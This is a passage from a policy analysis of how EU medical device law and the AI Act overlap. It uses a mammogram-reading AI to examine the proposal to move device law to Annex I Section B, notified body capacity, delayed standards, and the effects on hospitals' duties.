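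BVMed, which represents manufacturers, is more hopeful. By its count, almost all of the 51 notified bodies are already allowed to assess medical software, and it wants the authorities to designate those with enough experience "pragmatically", without a full new procedure. This would increase the number of designated bodies but not the number of people who can examine a model's training data, whom notified bodies have trouble hiring. BSI had been recruiting AI experts since 2021, according to its AI regulatory lead, Sarah Mathew, who told the panel that everyone was struggling to find them and that costs would rise as a result.

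### Why missing standards make assessments slower

Harmonised standards are meant to make this work easier. If a manufacturer follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal, the product is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, the burden of proving otherwise then falls on the authorities.

The standards for the AI Act are late. In early 2025, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC had about 35 pieces of work under way. Kilian and colleagues listed forecast voting dates of June 2026 for data quality, July for quality management and the end of September for risk management. Citation in the Official Journal comes only after these votes. Smith also concluded in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that the standards would miss the original deadline of August 2026. DIGITALEUROPE expects even the finished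 standards to cover only part of the legal requirements.

The maker of the mammogram reader needs a notified body anyway, so missing standards mainly make its assessment take longer. Without a standard for bias testing, for example, the company has to work out which tests are enough, and the notified body has to decide whether it agrees. Another notified body might decide differently. Companies told Kilian and colleagues that they did not know what evidence they would need on bias and robustness. At the €400 an hour assumed in the 2021 study for document review, each extra day costs the manufacturer about €3,000. It also takes up a day of a scarce expert's time, so other manufacturers wait longer.

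The later application date eases this problem. Kilian and colleagues feared that companies would have only six to eight months between publication of the standards and the deadline, while their interviewees needed at least twelve months to implement a single standard. If the standards are ready by mid-2027, device makers will have about a year. That may be enough for a company that already follows the MDR, but its notified body will also need that year to train its assessors on the standards.

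## Proposals to give device law precedence, and the replies

One article in a much larger reform of device law would take most medical AI out of the direct reach of the AI Act. Article 4 of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 16 December 2025, moves the MDR and IVDR from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. For the maker of the mammogram reader, the change would work as follows:

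1. The AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply to the reader directly. It would still count as high-risk, but only the provisions in Article 2(2) would apply to it.
2. The Commission could write AI requirements into device law. A new Article 5(7) of the MDR would let it amend the safety and performance requirements in Annex I by delegated act. It could also use implementing acts and "common specifications", which are technical rules it adopts where standards are missing or inadequate.
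3. When the Commission used these powers for high-risk AI, a new Article 5(8) would require it to take into account Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act.
4. The notified body would assess the reader under device law alone, including anything the Commission had added. According to recital 23, it should still meet the AI-specific conditions for notified bodies in Article 31 of the AI Act.

The Commission argues in the same recital that applying both laws in parallel "could lead to overlaps of requirements and stifle innovation". It offers little evidence for this. It did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered one neither necessary nor appropriate given the timing. It estimates that the whole reform would save more than €3 billion a year, but does not state in the explanatory memorandum how much of this would come from the AI change.

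The Commission also reports that stakeholders wanted device law to be more consistent with other EU laws, including those on AI. Companies and business associations sent 260 of the 427 submissions, and consumer organisations sent one. Stakeholders could want consistency without supporting Section B, since guidelines or shared standards could also make the two laws more consistent.

### Other ways to deal with the overlap

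In the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus on AI, Parliament wanted to go further than the Commission's proposal on device law. Its position of 26 March 2026 was to move all the laws in Section A, including those on toys and lifts, to Section B.

Germany has suggested treating device law as *lex specialis*, a specific law that takes precedence over a general one. In its usual legal meaning, this principle applies only where both laws govern the same matter. The MDR would then determine how a manufacturer manages clinical risk, but the AI Act would still require automatic logs, because the MDR has no general rule on them. Deciding when two provisions govern the same matter is difficult. A manufacturer could argue that the MDR's usability rules already cover human oversight, and its notified body could disagree.

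VDGH, the German diagnostics industry association, wants AI-specific rules placed within the MDR and IVDR, a position closer to the Commission's plan.

The notified body BSI would keep both laws. It favours a single procedure for designating notified bodies and wants them to check datasets. Manufacturers would still have to meet every requirement, but they might get an assessor sooner. BSI would also gain work from this arrangement.

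The table compares these proposals with Article 2(13) of the AI Act, which Parliament and the Council have already adopted.

| Approach | Risk management for the mammogram reader | Automatic logging |
|---|---|---|
| Section B for devices (Commission) or for all Section A laws (Parliament, March 2026) | MDR, plus anything the EU adds to it | No general duty unless the EU adds one to device law |
| *Lex specialis* in its usual meaning | MDR where both laws govern the same matter | AI Act |
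| Article 2(13) | Both laws, until a delegated act limits the AI Act's duties | AI Act, since the MDR offers no equivalent |
| Both laws with a single designation procedure (BSI) | Both laws | AI Act |

### Would the AI requirements survive the move?

MedTech Europe, BVMed, DIGITALEUROPE and COCIR, which represents makers of medical imaging and health IT, argue that every requirement would stay and only the law through which it applies would change. Bitkom's *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry's association, also supports the transfer as a way to avoid an unnecessary double burden.

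A single channel would let the manufacturer use one set of definitions in its technical file and apply one test instead of two each time it retrained the software. The reform would also improve device law's own test, because the manufacturer and the notified body could agree in advance on a plan for later changes.

Health Action International and the European organisations of doctors (CPME), consumers (BEUC) and hospitals (HOPE) dispute that the requirements would stay. So do the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, and TÜV AI.Lab, which the German TÜV testing companies set up. They argue that the requirements would depend on future acts with no guaranteed date or content, and that deployers' duties could lapse.

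The proposal's wording mostly supports this reply. Article 5(7) empowers the Commission to act but does not oblige it to, and recital 23 says it "may" lay down AI requirements "where needed". Article 5(8) uses "shall", but the duty it imposes begins only once the Commission has decided to adopt something. Neither paragraph sets a deadline, and the Commission could comply with both without ever adopting an AI requirement.

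The content of the requirements is just as undecided. The Bundesärztekammer (2026), the German Medical Association, objects that they could be lower than the AI Act's. The duty to "take into account" Articles 8 to 15 allows this, since the Commission could consider the AI Act's rules on training data and then adopt weaker ones.

Articles 102 to 109 of the AI Act use the same formula for products such as cars, aircraft and trains. It may work better there, because the EU regularly updates detailed technical rules for those products and has to consider the AI Act each time. Device law relies more on broad requirements and harmonised standards, so fewer occasions would prompt the Commission to act.

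The EU treaties also limit what the Commission could add, because delegated acts may change only the non-essential elements of a law. The Commission could probably use one to require better documentation of training images, which bears directly on safety. It is less clear that it could expand an annex about safety and performance to include a general duty to manage risks to fundamental rights. The proposal's section on fundamental rights mentions physical integrity, data protection, healthcare and the freedom to conduct a business, but not discrimination.

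Until the Commission acted, the mammogram reader would have to meet the MDR's existing requirements, including clinical evaluation. The reform would amend these requirements to mention cybersecurity explicitly. The company would not have to keep automatic logs, account for the origin of its training images or design the software to counter automation bias, except where the MDR's general safety rules already led it to do so.

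This gap would not open before 2 August 2028, so patients would lose nothing if the Commission adopted equivalent rules by then. The Commission might miss that date. The AI Act required it to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, and not until May.

The Bundesärztekammer wants to prevent the gap. It argues that if Parliament and the Council insist on moving the device laws, the move must not take effect until the new rules for AI devices and their operation are in force. This seems a reasonable test of the industry's argument, because companies that expect every requirement to stay would lose little by waiting for the new rules, apart from having to comply with both laws in the meantime.

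### Duties that the new powers do not cover

The argument about deployers is stronger than its supporters suggest. The hospital's duties are in Article 26 of the AI Act, which is not among the provisions that Article 2(2) keeps in force for Section B products. Those duties would end as soon as the move to Section B took effect, unless another part of the AI Act classifies the device as high-risk.

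The Commission would also have trouble restoring hospitals' duties. Article 5(8) refers only to Articles 8 to 15, and the power in Article 5(7) covers only Annex I of the MDR, which sets requirements for devices and the information supplied with them. The Commission could require the manufacturer to tell hospitals how to supervise the software, but it could hardly use that annex to make hospitals assign trained staff to the task. Member states could fill the gap in national law, but hospitals' duties would then differ between countries.

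Manufacturers could also lose the AI Act's legal basis for using data on ethnicity to look for bias, because Article 4a, which provides it, is not on the Article 2(2) list either. On a literal reading, the maker of the mammogram reader would have to find another basis in data protection law after the move, but would still be responsible under the MDR for any harm the bias causes.

Some devices might stay under the AI Act. Bitkom warns that AI devices could still be high-risk under Article 6(2) and Annex III, which would undermine the purpose of the reform. Software that triages emergency patients is the clearest example. Article 2(2) limits how the AI Act applies to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), but triage software may be high-risk under both Article 6(1) and Article 6(2), and the proposal does not settle which one prevails. The industry wants an exemption for such devices.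 The overlap would preserve some protection for patients, because hospitals would keep their duties for triage software even if they lost them for software that reads mammograms.

Industry also has less to gain from the move than it suggests. In a May position paper on the reform, MedTech Europe (2026) complains of "slow and unpredictable conformity assessment timelines" under device law itself. Moving AI requirements into device law would not speed up those assessments. Any time saved would have to come from the rest of the reform or from having fewer requirements to assess.

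### Software that could avoid notified-body review

The rest of the reform could change the AI Act's reach even if devices stay in Section A, because the high-risk requirements generally do not cover class I software. The law firm Gleiss Lutz writes that the current Rule 11 puts virtually no medical software in class I. If the revised rule put more software there, those products would avoid both notified body assessment and the high-risk requirements.

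The European Commission lists software, along with reusable surgical instruments, among the devices that its proposal would move to lower risk classes. TMF (2026), a German network for medical research, also reads the proposal as intended to put more systems in a lower class. According to RAPS, the Commission aims to match software classes more closely to clinical risk and to avoid classifying software too high.

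How much software would reach class I is uncertain. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* criticises the terms "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" in the new wording as too open to interpretation. The mammogram reader's score, for example, might only inform the radiologist's decision, but it might drive the decision if the clinic calls back every woman above a certain score. Cancer is serious enough that the reader would probably need a notified body in either case.

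The outcome is less certain for software for milder conditions, such as an app that grades acne from a photograph and suggests a treatment. If the app dropped to class I, the manufacturer could certify it without outside review and would have no duty under Article 10 of the AI Act to check whether the training photographs included enough people with darker skin. The small risk to health may justify the lower class, but bias does not depend on how serious the disease is.

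Software that stayed in class IIa or IIb would face lighter checks. The notified body would examine the technical documentation of one representative device from a group or category, and would look at more files during later surveillance only if data from the market raised concerns. If there were no safety issues, surveillance audits would happen only every two years, and unannounced audits would require a specific reason. Certificates would no longer expire after five years.

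A company that sells several similar image-reading programs could therefore put some of them on the market without a notified body ever examining their files. The current rules already let notified bodies examine only a sample of files, but they must examine more over time. Lighter surveillance matters more for AI than for a surgical instrument, because companies retrain software and hospitals may use it on patients unlike those in the original study.

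TÜV-Verband, the association of the German TÜV testing companies, objected to reducing audits and other checks in *Medizinprodukte* (July 2026). Its members earn money from audits, but the European Economic and Social Committee, which has no such interest, raises a similar concern in *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics/Simplification* (2026). The committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, welcomed the reform by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions. It also insisted that simpler assessments must not weaken oversight, and that strong monitoring after sale must compensate for more flexible rules before sale. None of its 17 recommendations mentions AI, although the title of the proposal names the AI Act.

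### What Parliament and the Council have decided

Parliament and the Council left the matter unsettled in their agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI on 7 May 2026. They moved only machinery to Section B, kept devices in Section A, postponed the high-risk requirements and created the equivalence mechanism in Article 2(13). *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* (Wery, 2026) lists the removal of double regulation among the results of the agreement. For medical devices, that is premature, because no duty disappears until the Commission uses the mechanism.

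Accounts of the deal differ on whether the Commission would do so through delegated or implementing acts. The published law provides for delegated acts, which give Parliament more influence because it can veto them, unlike implementing acts.

The European Parliament approved the agreement in June. Its press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), describes the measures as helping companies while leaving the law's main provisions in place.

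Article 2(13) and the move to Section B both rely on later decisions by the Commission. If the Commission does nothing, the AI Act's duties continue to apply under Article 2(13), but under Section B they stop applying and nothing replaces them. The device-law proposal also lacks Article 2(13)'s deadline and its condition that overall protection must not fall.

The proposal was still under consideration after the May deal. As EU health ministers met in Dublin on 30 September, the TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* warned that the device-law revision was reopening a decision that Parliament and the Council had only just made. Mathea Essinger, head of the association's Brussels office, said that the reform must not become a pretext for removing the AI rules for devices.

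The criticism is fair about the result, but the Commission had made its proposal nearly five months before the deal. In Parliament, the internal market and civil liberties committees handled the AI Act amendments, while the public health committee is responsible for the device-law revision. Members who deal mainly with device shortages and slow certification may see the AI Act differently from members who negotiated it.

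The public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee's changes "largely retain the original proposal". The TÜV-Verband criticised the position the same day, warning that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. These accounts suggest that the committee kept the move to Section B or something close to it. They do not show whether it added a deadline for the replacement rules or any protection for deployers' duties.

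The committee's vote does not change the law. The MDR and IVDR remain in Section A until Parliament and the Council agree on a final text and it takes effect. The Commission therefore has to keep working on delegated acts under Article 2(13), even though moving the two regulations out of Section A would make those acts largely pointless for devices. The maker of the mammogram reader likewise has to prepare for the AI Act's requirements in August 2028 without knowing whether they will still apply to its product by then.
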